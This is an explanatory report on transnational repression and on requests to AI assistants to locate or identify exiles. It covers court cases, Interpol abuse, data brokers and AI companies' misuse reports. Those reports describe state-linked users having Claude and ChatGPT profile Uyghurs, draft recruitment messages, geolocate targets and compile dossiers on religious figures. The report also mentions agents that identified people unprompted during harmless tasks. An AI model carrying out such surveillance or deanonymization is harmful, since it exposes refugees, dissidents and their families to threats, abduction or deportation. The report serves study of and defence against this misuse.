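# How AI assistants should handle requests to find or identify people who may be fleeing persecution

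## Transnational repression and the requests an assistant receives

Some governments pursue critics, journalists, members of minorities and refugees who have left the country. Before a government can threaten, abduct or kill such a person, or punish the family they left behind, it must learn who the person is and often where they are. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can now do part of that work by estimating where someone took a photograph, matching an anonymous account to a name, or compiling scattered posts into a file on one person. Reporters, war-crimes investigators and separated families want the same help for different reasons. The person or program that asks an assistant to find or identify someone (the requester) may therefore be acting for a family or a security service, and the person they want found (the sought person) may be waiting for news or hiding.

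### Repression across borders

A widely used definition of transnational repression is "governments reaching across borders to silence dissent among diasporas and exiles", from *Transnational Repression* by Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political freedom. The tactics Freedom House lists include assassination, abduction, unlawful deportation, revoked passports, abuse of the police network Interpol, digital threats and pressure on relatives. In the best-known case, Saudi agents murdered the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in their country's consulate in Istanbul in 2018.

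Governments also target people who have not expressed dissent. Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues (2026), in *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate*, a submission to Canada's refugee board, list among the targets of Chinese state monitoring people who simply belong to a persecuted ethnic or religious community. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*, Freedom House's latest count of incidents, advise governments to define transnational repression by three features: a state or its proxies commit it, the victims live abroad and share a national connection to that state, and it hinders rights such as expression, belief and association. They advise against listing tactics, because tactics change, or victims, because any list will omit somebody. The same advice applies to a company writing rules for an assistant, since a rule that protected journalists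 and activists by name would miss many of the people at risk.

Digital transnational repression is the same practice carried out with digital technology. *Digital Transnational Repression*, by Citizen Lab, a research unit at the University of Toronto, lists spyware, phishing, surveillance, online harassment, disinformation and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) as forms of it. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026) stresses that a state can apply such pressure without any security forces nearby. Digital repression can also prepare for later action by officers who are near the target.

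### Refugees, asylum-seekers, exiles and everyone else

The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group, and who for that reason cannot or will not rely on that country's protection. According to UNHCR's *Handbook on Procedures and Criteria for Determining Refugee Status* (2019), the UN refugee agency's guide for officials, a person is a refugee as soon as they meet this definition, and later official recognition only confirms it.

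An asylum-seeker is someone whose claim for asylum is still open. UNHCR's *Asylum-seekers* also includes people who intend to apply but have not yet done so, though some countries use the term only for people who have applied and await a final decision. UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) counts almost 9 million people waiting for a decision at the end of 2025. "Exile" has no such legal definition. Dirks and colleagues use it for people who had to leave their country and remain active on its affairs or on causes that matter to their community, through advocacy, research, journalism or art.

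Many people at risk fit none of these categories on paper. *Democracies are scrambling to respond as transnational repression worsens*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes Chinese, Indian, Saudi and other students in the United States and Britain who allege that embassy officers threatened them over mildly critical posts. Such students may hold ordinary visas and may never have thought of claiming asylum. A Canadian-born daughter of Uyghur parents has a Canadian passport and no need for asylum. Even when someone has a formal status, an assistant has no register to check, because asylum authorities generally keep their files confidential. The lack of a recorded status is therefore very weak evidence that a person is safe.

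### Finding people from public material

Open-source intelligence means finding things out from material anyone can obtain, such as posts, photos, maps and public records. A reporter who compares a bystander's video of an air strike with a published satellite image is practising it. Geolocation is the narrower task of working out where someone took a photo or video, or where a person is. A legible bakery sign may be enough to identify the town. Re-identification links an anonymous or pseudonymous account or text to a real person. If an unnamed account mentions, over two years, a nursing job, a move to Malmö and a brother in prison, very few people will fit all three details.

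Uplift is how much more a requester can do with the assistant than with the tools already at hand. An assistant provides almost no uplift by repeating an address from a public directory, but a great deal by finding one that would take an analyst a week of reading posts in a language the requester does not know. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a misuse report (a company's published account of users it banned and what they tried to do), breaks uplift down into speed, scale and depth. Its surveillance cases include a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit that once needed many teams of analysts and now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month from a single office. According to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that AI was making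 state surveillance cheaper but not changing whom governments target. If so, the people newly exposed are those whom governments already wanted to watch but could not afford to.

### From request to harm

A state usually takes four steps to get from asking an assistant a question to harming a person abroad. It picks a person of interest out of a crowd, identifies them by name, finds out where they are, and then reaches them or their relatives.

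Picking people out mostly means reading in bulk, which language models do well. Anthropic reports that an Iranian unit had Claude analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. Naming someone means re-identifying an anonymous person or recognising a face. Locating someone may mean finding their country, city or home address, and the danger differs greatly between these.

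The last link is mostly the work of people such as police officers, hired attackers and consular officials, but an assistant can still contribute to it. In another of Anthropic's cases, an operator aligned with the Chinese government, who knew no Arabic, used Claude over several days to draft and translate messages in Syrian dialect. The operator was trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria, and also noted which targets still had family in Xinjiang.

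A government may not need the address of someone who has fled if it can reach their relatives, because it can then act as soon as it has a name. Masih Alinejad, an Iranian journalist, was living in the United States when Iran arrested her brother, who received an eight-year sentence. Freedom House also describes a Uyghur woman in Canada who received a call from Chinese police threatening to detain her family. It ranks family intimidation, along with digital threats, as the easiest and most common forms of transnational repression. An assistant that identifies the person behind an anonymous account but withholds the address may therefore already have given the requester everything they needed.

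Relatives abroad can also be tracked themselves. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Silenced by Surveillance* recounts how Pegasus spyware infected the phone of a daughter of the Rwandan dissident Paul Rusesabagina while she was lobbying European officials for his release from prison. She later said that the spyware's operators had known "precisely where I was".

It is unknown how often an assistant's answer has led to an attack. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) analyses Anthropic's cases and acknowledges that they do not prove the reconnaissance led to physical attacks, according to a Chinese-language digest, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026). An AI company has documented the early steps toward an attack and human rights groups have documented the later ones, but so far nobody has publicly connected the two in a single case.

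### What requesters ask for

The requests fall into seven types, and an innocent person might make any of them.

| Request | Link it serves | An ordinary reason to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Name the person in a photo | Naming | An archivist is captioning a donated picture |
| Say where someone took a photo | Locating | A reporter doubts that protest footage is genuine |
| Unmask an anonymous account | Naming | The target of online threats is preparing a complaint |
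| Find a current address | Locating | A brother lost contact during a war |
| List the members of a group or the people at an event | Picking out | A historian is writing about an exile party |
| Give the venue, route or programme of an exile event | Reaching | Somebody wants to attend |
| Build software that does any of these | All of them, repeatedly | A newsroom needs a verification tool |

The requests differ in how many levels of precision an assistant can choose from. When asked where a photo was taken, an assistant can give no location, or name the country, the city or the specific site. A request to unmask an account allows fewer options, and even a description such as "a nurse in Malmö" can narrow the possibilities almost as much as a name would.

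Requests for lists and venues are easy to overlook because they don't name anyone. A list of members gives the requester people to look for when they had none before. Anthropic caught a Chinese municipal security bureau asking for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Organisers often publish such details so that people will come, so any one answer may help the requester only slightly. The surrounding work, which included profiles of individual activists and daily briefings on dissidents overseas, indicated what the request was for.

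Software differs from the other six because the requester may never mention a person and the product remains usable after the conversation ends. A consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a platform for intercepting traffic on all the country's mobile networks and generating dossiers on targets, though Claude wrote no dossiers itself. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reported that Anthropic banned the accounts, but the government went on to run the platform locally with other models. That system was used for domestic surveillance, but the engineering would not prevent such a tool from being used across borders. An assistant asked for names or addresses can refuse the next request, but it can only refuse to help with software while someone is building it.

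### Chatbots, search and agents

How much these requests yield depends on what information the assistant can reach. A chatbot that answers from memory has only what it retained from training, which is plentiful for public figures but patchy, outdated or wrong for private people. Such a chatbot can still do harm, because the requester can supply the material. The operator who targeted Uyghurs in Syria used separate tools to extract messages from over a hundred WhatsApp groups, then used Claude offline to match identities across platforms and profile individuals.

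With web search, an assistant is not limited to what it learned in training. It can read this morning's post or a newly published staff list, and can check one page against another. An agent given a goal can also choose its own searches, read the results, revise its guess and continue, perhaps for hours, with nobody looking at the intermediate steps. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which researchers collected profiles of people whose identities they knew, removed the names, links and account handles, and gave the remaining description to an agent with web search. The agent had to identify each person from start to finish, where earlier methods had needed a good deal of manual work.

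Agents can also identify people without being asked to, as they sometimes did during harmless tasks in the experiments of *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026). And a request may come from a scheduled program, with no person present. In *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*, Harrison and Wisniak (2026) warn of agents that watch a diaspora around the clock, unmask its activists and map who knows whom. Their warning is partly about what such agents could do, and they concede that the public record is incomplete, but Anthropic's cases already include daily automated reports on dissidents abroad.

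### What the assistant cannot check

An assistant usually cannot verify who is asking, because it has only the text of the request and perhaps some earlier conversation, and anyone can claim to be a journalist. State actors put some effort into impersonation. In April 2026 Citizen Lab identified two actors aligned with the Chinese government that had been targeting and impersonating journalists and civil society groups. Anthropic found an operation, which it linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, running a front organisation that had copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published human rights reports under that identity. A real reporter in exile can give an assistant little more evidence of who they are than these impostors can.

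Some requesters reveal their purpose or employer. Users in one Chinese operation instructed Claude to adopt "China's standpoint" and asked for each target's exploitable weaknesses, and one mentioned being an information security officer for the state. The wording of a request can therefore provide some evidence of intent, though mainly when the requester is careless.

The assistant knows even less about the person being sought. An official deciding an asylum claim can question the applicant and relies chiefly on the applicant's own statements, which UNHCR tells officials to weigh against conditions in the country of origin. The assistant can't question the person being sought, and its only account of them comes from whoever is looking for them. It can't tell from a photo of a man outside a café, for example, that he changed his name when he moved.

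Official paperwork would not reliably show that a request is legitimate. Interpol knows which government has sent it a request, and it employs 45 people to review Red Notices, which ask police forces worldwide to find a wanted person. They review an average of more than 10,000 notices a year, and politically motivated ones still get through, as Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan document. In March 2025, Kenyan police detained Yassir Arman, a Sudanese opposition politician, at Nairobi airport on a notice that Sudan had requested. They released him a day later, once the authorities recognised that the notice was politically motivated.

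## Recorded cases of states finding exiles

Freedom House keeps the fullest public count of physical attacks by governments on people who have left their countries. It has recorded 1,375 incidents in 107 host countries between 2014 and 2025, and attributes them to at least 54 governments. The count is good evidence of which governments do this and where, but evidence of how they found a particular person comes from trials and reports on single cases, which are far fewer.

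### What Freedom House counts

Under the method Freedom House published in 2022, coders work from news reports, UN and government documents, and human rights groups' findings. They count six kinds of incident: assassination (including attempts), assault, detention, rendition, unlawful deportation and unexplained disappearance. A detention counts only if it lasts more than 12 hours and the home government requested it. Rendition means forcible return with no legal process or only a pretence of one, while an unlawful deportation follows some procedure but violates the person's rights under it.

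Coders then give each incident two scores from 0 to 3. The first rates the source. A court ruling or UN document scores 3 and a social media post scores 0, and Freedom House leaves incidents with a source score of 0 out of the data it shares. The second rates how likely the home government is to have been responsible, with one point each for a known campaign against the person or their group, a clear political motive, and a clear means of carrying out the act. None of these points requires proof that an official ordered the act, so some entries rest on well-founded suspicion.

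Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan count 126 new incidents in 2025, including 49 detentions and 48 unlawful deportations. The other 29 were killings, assaults, renditions and disappearances. More than half of the 126 took place in South-East Asia and East Africa, and only 14 in Europe. China is responsible for the most incidents over the whole period, with 319, followed by Turkey with 160 and Russia with 100, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Transnational Repression" and U.S. Policy* (2026). Freedom House's *Ten Findings from Ten Years of Data on Transnational Repression*, which summarises the previous edition of the data, gives a total of 1,219 incidents. The total has since grown by 156, to 1,375. Only 126 of the added incidents are from 2025, so the other 30 are presumably older cases that were discovered later.

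Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* estimates that the incidents the organisation records are only a small fraction of those that occur. The count deliberately leaves out online threats, spyware and pressure on relatives. For these, coders note only whether a government uses the tactic. Gorokhovskaia told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (*‘Escalating efforts’*) that there is "a whole universe" of such digital and indirect repression, which is harder to track and validate. The count also usually excludes immigration detention that does not end in deportation, unless there is evidence that a foreign government was behind it.

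The largest gap for anyone deciding what an AI assistant should reveal is that the published method has no field for how the government found the person. Coders do record the victim's activities, the accusations against them and whether an Interpol notice contributed.

### A hidden address in New Jersey

A trial in Brooklyn produced the clearest account of a state searching for someone's address. China wanted a man living in New Jersey, called John Doe #1 in court papers, to return and face corruption charges. It had pursued him and his wife since 2012 under Operation Fox Hunt, its programme for bringing wanted people back from abroad. The family had tried to keep their address out of public records.

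The U.S. Department of Justice's *Private Investigator Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison* describes what prosecutors proved. Zhu Yong, who was working with Chinese officials, hired Michael McMahon, a retired New York police sergeant turned private investigator. McMahon gathered sensitive information about the man they were looking for and watched the New Jersey home of one of the man's relatives. In April 2017 Chinese officials threatened to jail the man's sister, who lived in China, to make his 82-year-old father travel to that relative's home. The father had recently suffered a brain haemorrhage, and a doctor had to accompany him. McMahon learned the man's address by following the father from the relative's home, and passed it on at once.

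About seventeen months later, two men went to the house, pounded on the door and tried to get in. In a note they left, they told the man that his wife and children would be all right if he gave himself up to serve ten years in prison. This was frightening, but it does not seem to fit any of Freedom House's six categories, since nobody was hurt, detained or deported.

The father's journey put pressure on the son and also revealed where he lived. ProPublica, which investigated Fox Hunt, reports that bringing a relative over like this was a tactic known as an "emotional bomb". McMahon also looked into the couple's daughter, including her university residence and what she studied. A question about an old man's travel plans or a student's hall of residence can therefore be part of a search for somebody else, and an assistant that protected only the person named in the request would miss it.

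Because of the corruption charges, a requester could truthfully have told an assistant that the man was wanted in a criminal case, and official Chinese statements would have supported this. McMahon admitted after his arrest that he knew his employers wanted to get the man back to China to prosecute him. He received more than $19,000 for his part, which gives some idea of what a government was willing to pay in 2017 for an address it could not look up.

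### Informants, watchers and insiders

Other governments and other branches of the Chinese state have also relied on people close to the target. Shujun Wang, a Chinese American scholar, helped found a pro-democracy group in New York and reported on dissidents to China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors said he led this double life for more than a decade, according to ABC News' *Man known as pro-democracy activist convicted in US of giving China intel*. Members of such a group will tell a founder things they would never post, so searching public material can't replace an informant, though it may help a handler decide which group to infiltrate.

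Lu Jianwang helped set up an undeclared Chinese police station in an office building in Manhattan's Chinatown. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bronx Man Convicted of Operating Police Station for the Chinese Government*, his handler at the Ministry of Public Security asked him to locate a pro-democracy advocate who had fled to the United States. Newser, drawing on Reuters, places the advocate in California and notes that nobody alleged any harm to the advocate. Despite its size, the ministry evidently either did not know where the advocate was or wanted somebody local to confirm it.

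Lu's methods are harder to establish. FBI agents found that messages with the handler had been deleted from the phones they seized from Lu and his co-defendant. In May 2026 a jury convicted Lu of acting as an illegal agent and obstructing justice. Newsday (2026) reports that the jury acquitted him of a related conspiracy charge and that his lawyers said prosecutors had misrepresented a community leader's bureaucratic misstep.

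In November 2026 a British jury found Mostafa Sepahvand and Farhad Manesh guilty of spying for Iran's intelligence service. Between August 2024 and March 2025 they had carried out surveillance and reconnaissance on targets including two journalists, a lawyer and a media production professional, and Sepahvand had also been ready to attack people physically, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran pair guilty of spying on London-based journalists 'for Tehran'* (2026). The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ welcomes conviction of 2 Iranians who spied on journalists* (2026) identifies the journalists' employer as Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster. The station's offices in north-west London are publicly known, so the seven months of surveillance were presumably meant to find out other things, such as where people lived, when they came and went, or who was guarding them.

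States can also find exiles through a company's employees. The U.S. Department of Justice charged ten people, including six Chinese police officers and a former executive who had worked in China for an American telecommunications company, with conspiring to harass people and to transfer means of identification. The defendants have not stood trial, and prosecutors believe all of them live in China. If the charges are true, someone at the company helped the officers. An employee with access to account records can often identify a user without searching for anything.

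The best-known assassination plots offer limited evidence of how states find exiles. The Congressional Research Service lists Iranian plots since 2020 to kidnap or kill an Iranian-American dissident in New York, and two plots in 2023 against Sikhs in Canada and the United States with alleged links to the Indian government. A US court sentenced two Russian mob leaders to 25 years each in October 2025 over one of the Iranian plots, and an Indian national pleaded guilty in February 2026 to plotting the New York killing of a US citizen. The Service's short summary covers who was behind the plots but not how anyone located the victims. The use of hired criminals is still relevant, because a gunman who has never met the victim depends on someone else for the victim's name, appearance and location. A precise answer from an AI assistant is therefore more useful to a government that hires others to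 carry out its attacks.

### Harassment that needs no address

In April 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice charged 34 officers of China's national police with conspiracy to transmit threats and conspiracy to commit interstate harassment, according to The Record's *DOJ charges 34 with operating Chinese gov’t troll farm that harassed dissidents*. Prosecutors allege that their group, the "912 Special Project Working Group", which the department called a troll farm, used fake accounts to attack critics of the Chinese government in the United States. Stars and Stripes (2023) describes an example from the court documents in which a Facebook user supposedly from the Philippines posted a video insulting a critic who had fled to New York, and other accounts joined in.

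For this kind of work, an officer needs to know which account belongs to which critic, or just which account to attack, but not where the critic lives. So withholding addresses would not have hindered the 912 group.

Posts can also provoke a physical attack. Mwabili Mwagodi, an outspoken participant in Kenya's 2024 protests, briefly disappeared in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, in July 2025, just after he criticised Kenya's security forces online. His post may explain why someone targeted him, but it doesn't show how they found him.

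### Host governments and border checks

Host-country officials took part in 780 (64%) of the 1,219 incidents that Freedom House recorded up to the end of 2024. Freedom House also found that 369 people or groups ran into trouble while travelling, at places such as airports, stations and border crossings. The two figures overlap, and neither proves that the home government already knew where the person was, because host police may have acted on a tip. But they suggest that a government often gets hold of people through another state's records and checkpoints.

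In the largest single case of 2025, Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China in February after holding them in immigration detention for more than a decade. No search was needed, because Thai officials had always known where the men were and China's government could have asked them. The decision was political. Thailand's deputy foreign minister said the deportation had helped the country avoid retaliation from China, although other countries had offered to take the men. In another Thai case, immigration sweeps caught religious leaders and activists from Vietnam's Hmong and Montagnard minorities, and Vietnamese police then got access to them in detention and pressed them to go home.

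Something similar may have happened in the United States. The Iranian American Legal Defense Fund alleges that US immigration officers let Iranian consular staff visit detainees to persuade them to return to Iran, and that these detainees were among dozens of asylum-seekers later flown there. Officials on such a visit may not know which detainees are Christian converts or protesters until someone matches a face or name to an online post. That step is speculation, since neither the Thai nor the American reports describe it, but an assistant could plausibly be asked to do it.

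Public events also expose people. The Ugandan opposition politician Kizza Besigye disappeared in November 2024 while in Nairobi for a local activist's book launch, and is now on trial for treason in Uganda. Kenya at first denied involvement, then admitted that its police had helped Ugandan agents. Abdulhakim Idris, a Uyghur author with a US passport, flew to Malaysia to launch a translation of his book. Officers detained him on arrival, held him for more than 15 hours and deported him. He told ICIJ that Beijing had clearly applied pressure. The Chinese embassy in Washington dismisses allegations of transnational repression as fabrications. Anyone who read an announcement of either launch would have known roughly when and where to expect the guests. It is not clear that the authorities needed an announcement, since border officers see every passport.

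### Interpol

A government that asks Interpol for a Red Notice need not know which country the person is in, because police anywhere may stop them. Under its rules, Interpol presumes that what member states submit is reasonable, even when the state has a poor human rights record, as Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan point out. In May 2025, Interpol issued notices against Ivania Cruz and Rudy Joya, two Salvadoran lawyers in Spain. It later withdrew the notices as politically motivated, but the two still had to fight extradition before Spain granted them asylum in 2026.

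Interpol has applied extra checks to Russia's requests since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Leaked documents showed that it still approved 90% of them, and that about half of the people who complained about a notice got it removed. Only people who know or suspect that a notice exists can complain, and most notices are secret. Old notices can also stay in the system. Croatian police detained the Turkmen activist Aya Niyazova in 2022, and Polish border guards stopped her in September 2025 on the same notice, which apparently no one had deleted.

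Freedom House links only 11 incidents in 2025 to Interpol. The number is small because Freedom House counts a notice only if it leads to at least 12 hours of detention or to an unlawful deportation. Governments can also use less familiar Interpol files. The Community of Democracies' *Handbook on Countering Transnational Repression* (2026) describes how a state can list a person's car as stolen, so that police seize it at a checkpoint, or list a valid passport as lost, so that the holder may be refused entry to the country where they live.

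An answer can do harm without giving someone's exact location. An attacker needs a place and a time, but a government that wants another state to arrest someone needs only to know which country the person is in. If it uses a Red Notice, it needs only a confirmed identity. Confirming that somebody has reached Thailand may therefore be enough to lead to detention or deportation, the most common kinds of physical repression.

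### Spyware and location data for sale

Spyware on a phone directly reveals its owner's location, as the daughter of the Rwandan dissident Paul Rusesabagina discovered. According to the Congressional Research Service, US intelligence agencies counted at least 74 countries that contracted with private companies for commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023.

A government can also buy location data collected by ordinary apps. Many apps send a phone's location to advertising firms and data brokers, along with an advertising number that identifies the device. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) examines a surveillance system that uses this data and is sold by the US company Penlink. According to leaked and public documents, the system provides records from up to 500 million devices, updated every four to 24 hours and going back as far as three years. The records do not include names, but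 a phone's location at night and during working hours is usually enough to identify one person. Police in Tucson, Arizona, used the system to find the home and workplace of a man and his partner.

Penlink's customers include Hungary's domestic intelligence service, El Salvador's national police and US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Its data extend across borders, and sample screens track one man in Abu Dhabi and another traveller from Germany through Austria to Hungary. Penlink told Citizen Lab that its data suppliers obtain users' consent and filter out sensitive locations, and that customers use its tools to find kidnapped children and fight trafficking. Much of the location data on the advertising market is inaccurate, but individuals are still at risk because a government looking for one person only needs that person's phone to be in the data.

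Citizen Lab's key findings include no case of a government using Webloc to trace one of its own exiles. El Salvador's police bought it in 2021, four years before the Red Notices against Cruz and Joya, but Freedom House does not suggest that it played any part in their case. *It Is Time to Ban the Sale of Precise Geolocation* (Uren, 2026) argues that foreign intelligence services can acquire the same data and build their own platforms, and that it would be naive to expect them not to. This is probably right, given how openly brokers trade the data, but it is still an inference from the market.

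Webloc is an add-on to Tangles, a product that searches social media, recognises faces and extracts locations from posts and photos. Security services could buy much of what an AI assistant now offers before chatbots could do it well. Meta banned the original developer, Cobwebs, from its platforms in 2021 and reported that customers had frequently targeted activists and opposition politicians in Hong Kong and Mexico, which Cobwebs denied. An assistant helps a government with a Tangles licence less than it helps a poorer government or a proxy working alone, though it may still save the richer government a good deal of labour.

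### When location was the missing piece

For each of the main cases, we can ask whether the government knew where the person was and, if not, whether it could easily have found out by searching public material.

| Case | Did the government lack the location? | Could a public search have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Couple in New Jersey (China) | Yes, as prosecutors proved | Perhaps, though the family had tried to stay out of public records |
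| Activist in California (China) | Probably, or it wanted confirmation | Unknown |
| Iran International staff in London (Iran) | Not the workplace; perhaps homes and routines | The workplace easily, routines only in part |
| Critics in the US (China's 912 group) | Irrelevant to online harassment | Not needed |
| Uyghur men in Thailand (China) | No, they were in Thai custody | Not needed |
| Besigye in Nairobi (Uganda) | Unknown | Perhaps, if somebody had announced his visit |
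| Niyazova in Poland (Turkmenistan) | Possibly, but the notice made it unnecessary | Not needed |

The New Jersey case is the only one in which a court established the whole sequence: the family hid their address, the Chinese government lacked it, and men came to the door after McMahon obtained it. Even there, it is uncertain whether an AI assistant would have made a difference. McMahon, a former detective, had sensitive information about the target but still ended up following a car carrying the target's elderly father, which suggests that records alone were not enough. But in 2017 he had no software that could read years of a family's posts and compare the background of each picture with a map. If such a search had worked, China could have obtained the address without threatening the sister or flying in the father, although it might have brought him anyway for the emotional effect.

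People who protect exiles act as if location matters. In October 2025 French police moved the founder of a Russian prisoners' rights group between safehouses until they could arrest the suspects in a possible plot to kill him. Intelligence officials in Costa Rica advised a Nicaraguan journalist to move house and avoid public spaces. Neither measure would make much sense if attackers could always find their target again easily. Few exiles get this kind of help, and for the rest a hard-to-find address may be their main protection.

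The available cases probably understate how often governments search for exiles from a desk. Authorities in New York and London can arrest an informant or a man who watches a house, and a trial then reveals what he did. When an officer in another country finds an address online, they have nobody within reach to arrest and little evidence to seize. The 34 officers of the 912 group, for example, remain at large. The detailed cases also come mostly from the United States and Britain, while most of the 2025 incidents took place in South-East Asia and East Africa, where governments that helped with an abduction have little reason to explain how it was done. Evidence of desk searches is more likely to be in the logs of data brokers, search engines and AI companies. Of these, only some AI companies have begun to publish what they find.

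## AI companies' reports of misuse against exiles

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published misuse reports since February 2024, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, since at least March 2025. Investigators at both companies can read a user's request to find an exile and the model's answer, though they seldom learn what the user did with the answer. Courts and human rights groups mostly have to reconstruct the search from what happened afterwards.

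### Requests to ChatGPT in 2025

In February 2025 OpenAI described users who were designing a social media monitoring tool that they said was for Chinese security forces. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), an OpenAI case study from that October, covers users with narrower aims. One of them, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. The proposal did not define that category.

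The user asked only for a document, not for help building the system, and OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used such a system. The word "inflow" suggests an authority worried about arrivals in its own area, so the travellers may have been inside China. Either way, ChatGPT could save an official some writing, but the system would find people using police files and booking records that a state can demand from carriers.

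One other user asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organisers. OpenAI does not say whether the model declined to identify them or could not find their names. If it could not find the names, a later model with better search might be able to identify them.

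OpenAI also banned a user who wanted a daily digest of sensitive news, such as coverage of the Tiananmen Square anniversary and the Dalai Lama's birthday. Another user was preparing project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six social networks, including X and Facebook, for ethnic, religious and political content. This user did not use ChatGPT to do the scanning. OpenAI concluded that these were individuals using a chatbot for their work rather than agencies adopting it.

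OpenAI's full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), also describes a group of hackers whose targets matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. They used ChatGPT to write phishing emails, which trick the recipient into opening a file or giving up a password. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and organisations associated with ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. The emails were typically short and polite and came from an invented academic or conference organiser. An exile group's inbox may hold home addresses and travel plans that its members would never post, so a successful phishing email can reveal more than a search of public material.

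### "Cyber special operations"

The last case study in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) is about a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had ChatGPT edit periodic status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", campaigns to discredit and silence critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. One report claimed that 300 people were working on such campaigns in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere.

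The user said the teams had set up a website that published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents to put psychological pressure on them. The name the user gave matched the logo of a real site. In May 2024, OpenAI had linked that site to Spamouflage, a propaganda network that Meta attributes to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The site was therefore online well before the user described it to ChatGPT. OpenAI found no sign that its models had generated the campaign material it traced. How the teams obtained the dissidents' details is unknown.

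Operators allegedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. They also allegedly circulated a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for another dissident, Jie Lijian. OpenAI does not confirm the impersonation, but Voice of America's Chinese service reported on the fake obituaries in 2023.

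ChatGPT only edited the user's reports. If it had refused, the user could have sent them to superiors in rougher prose. No dissident would have been safer, and OpenAI would have known much less about the operations.

The people the user described harassing included Li Ying, a Chinese dissident abroad known as "Teacher Li", whose X account collects protest footage and censored news from China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes other users who asked ChatGPT for publicly available information about Li and for short comments insulting him. They probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks, but OpenAI does not say how it answered the request for information. A student of Chinese politics might well ask who Li is,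 so only the request for insults showed that these users meant him harm. Anthropic found that a Chinese police unit using Claude had been monitoring the same X account, which means that at least three groups of users, across two companies' assistants, were interested in Li.

The June report also describes users whose vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system. They wanted a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store them and send risk alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing the data, but did not suggest how to collect it.

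### Chinese agencies and contractors using Claude

The surveillance cases Anthropic reported date from January to July 2026, and in several of them Claude did the surveillance work itself. In the operation against Uyghurs in Syria, one user used Claude for most stages of an intelligence operation. Claude turned messages from WhatsApp groups and Telegram channels into Chinese-language records, then profiled people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. It scored candidates by how approachable they were, drafted and translated the recruitment messages, and advised the user during the conversations. The user offered payment for reports on Uyghur armed units.

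The user also had Claude locate particular Uyghur businesses and other points of interest in Syria. Anthropic lists geolocating individuals among the tasks, but does not say how precise the results were or whether they were correct.

China could defend part of this work as counter-terrorism. The fighters had recently joined the new Syrian army, in units that the Chinese government designates as terrorist. Someone could truthfully have described the task as research on armed groups. But the same user also planned a campaign of mass reporting and bot activity against exiled Uyghur journalists, notably those at the *Uyghur Post*. Someone who saw only the questions about Syrian militias would not have known that the user was also targeting journalists.

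The users who compiled dossiers on religious figures were interested in Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and the Tibetan administration in exile, and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. They collected birth dates, birthplaces, dates of immigration and social media handles, as well as floor plans and structural diagrams of places of worship. They also had a file on a college instructor at an institution affiliated with Falun Gong, who is unlikely to have staff or security. Cardinals are public figures who have staff and sometimes security.

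A local Chinese state security bureau made the requests about the march in Vancouver and the Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. It also wanted details of screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. Anthropic regards this as scouting ahead of an operation and calls it the most serious of three linked cases, but does not say whether Claude supplied the venues or what happened at the events. The bureau drew on a list of civil society websites for its daily briefings on dissidents, which described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism. It eventually wrote up its routine as a manual, presumably because it expected more of its staff to use Claude, and included an instruction for Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state.

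Another operation, probably run by a contractor, processed between 15 and more than 30 foreign news articles a day. It used Claude to score each article for political sensitivity and to write briefings on dissidents, minorities and human rights groups. Some of the briefings recommended measures that only a government could take.

### Iranian units and their lists

Two Iranian units held 16 Claude accounts between them. One unit claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets, which produced a list of 39 accounts belonging to the opposition and the diaspora. Anthropic does not say whether the unit knew who was behind all 39.

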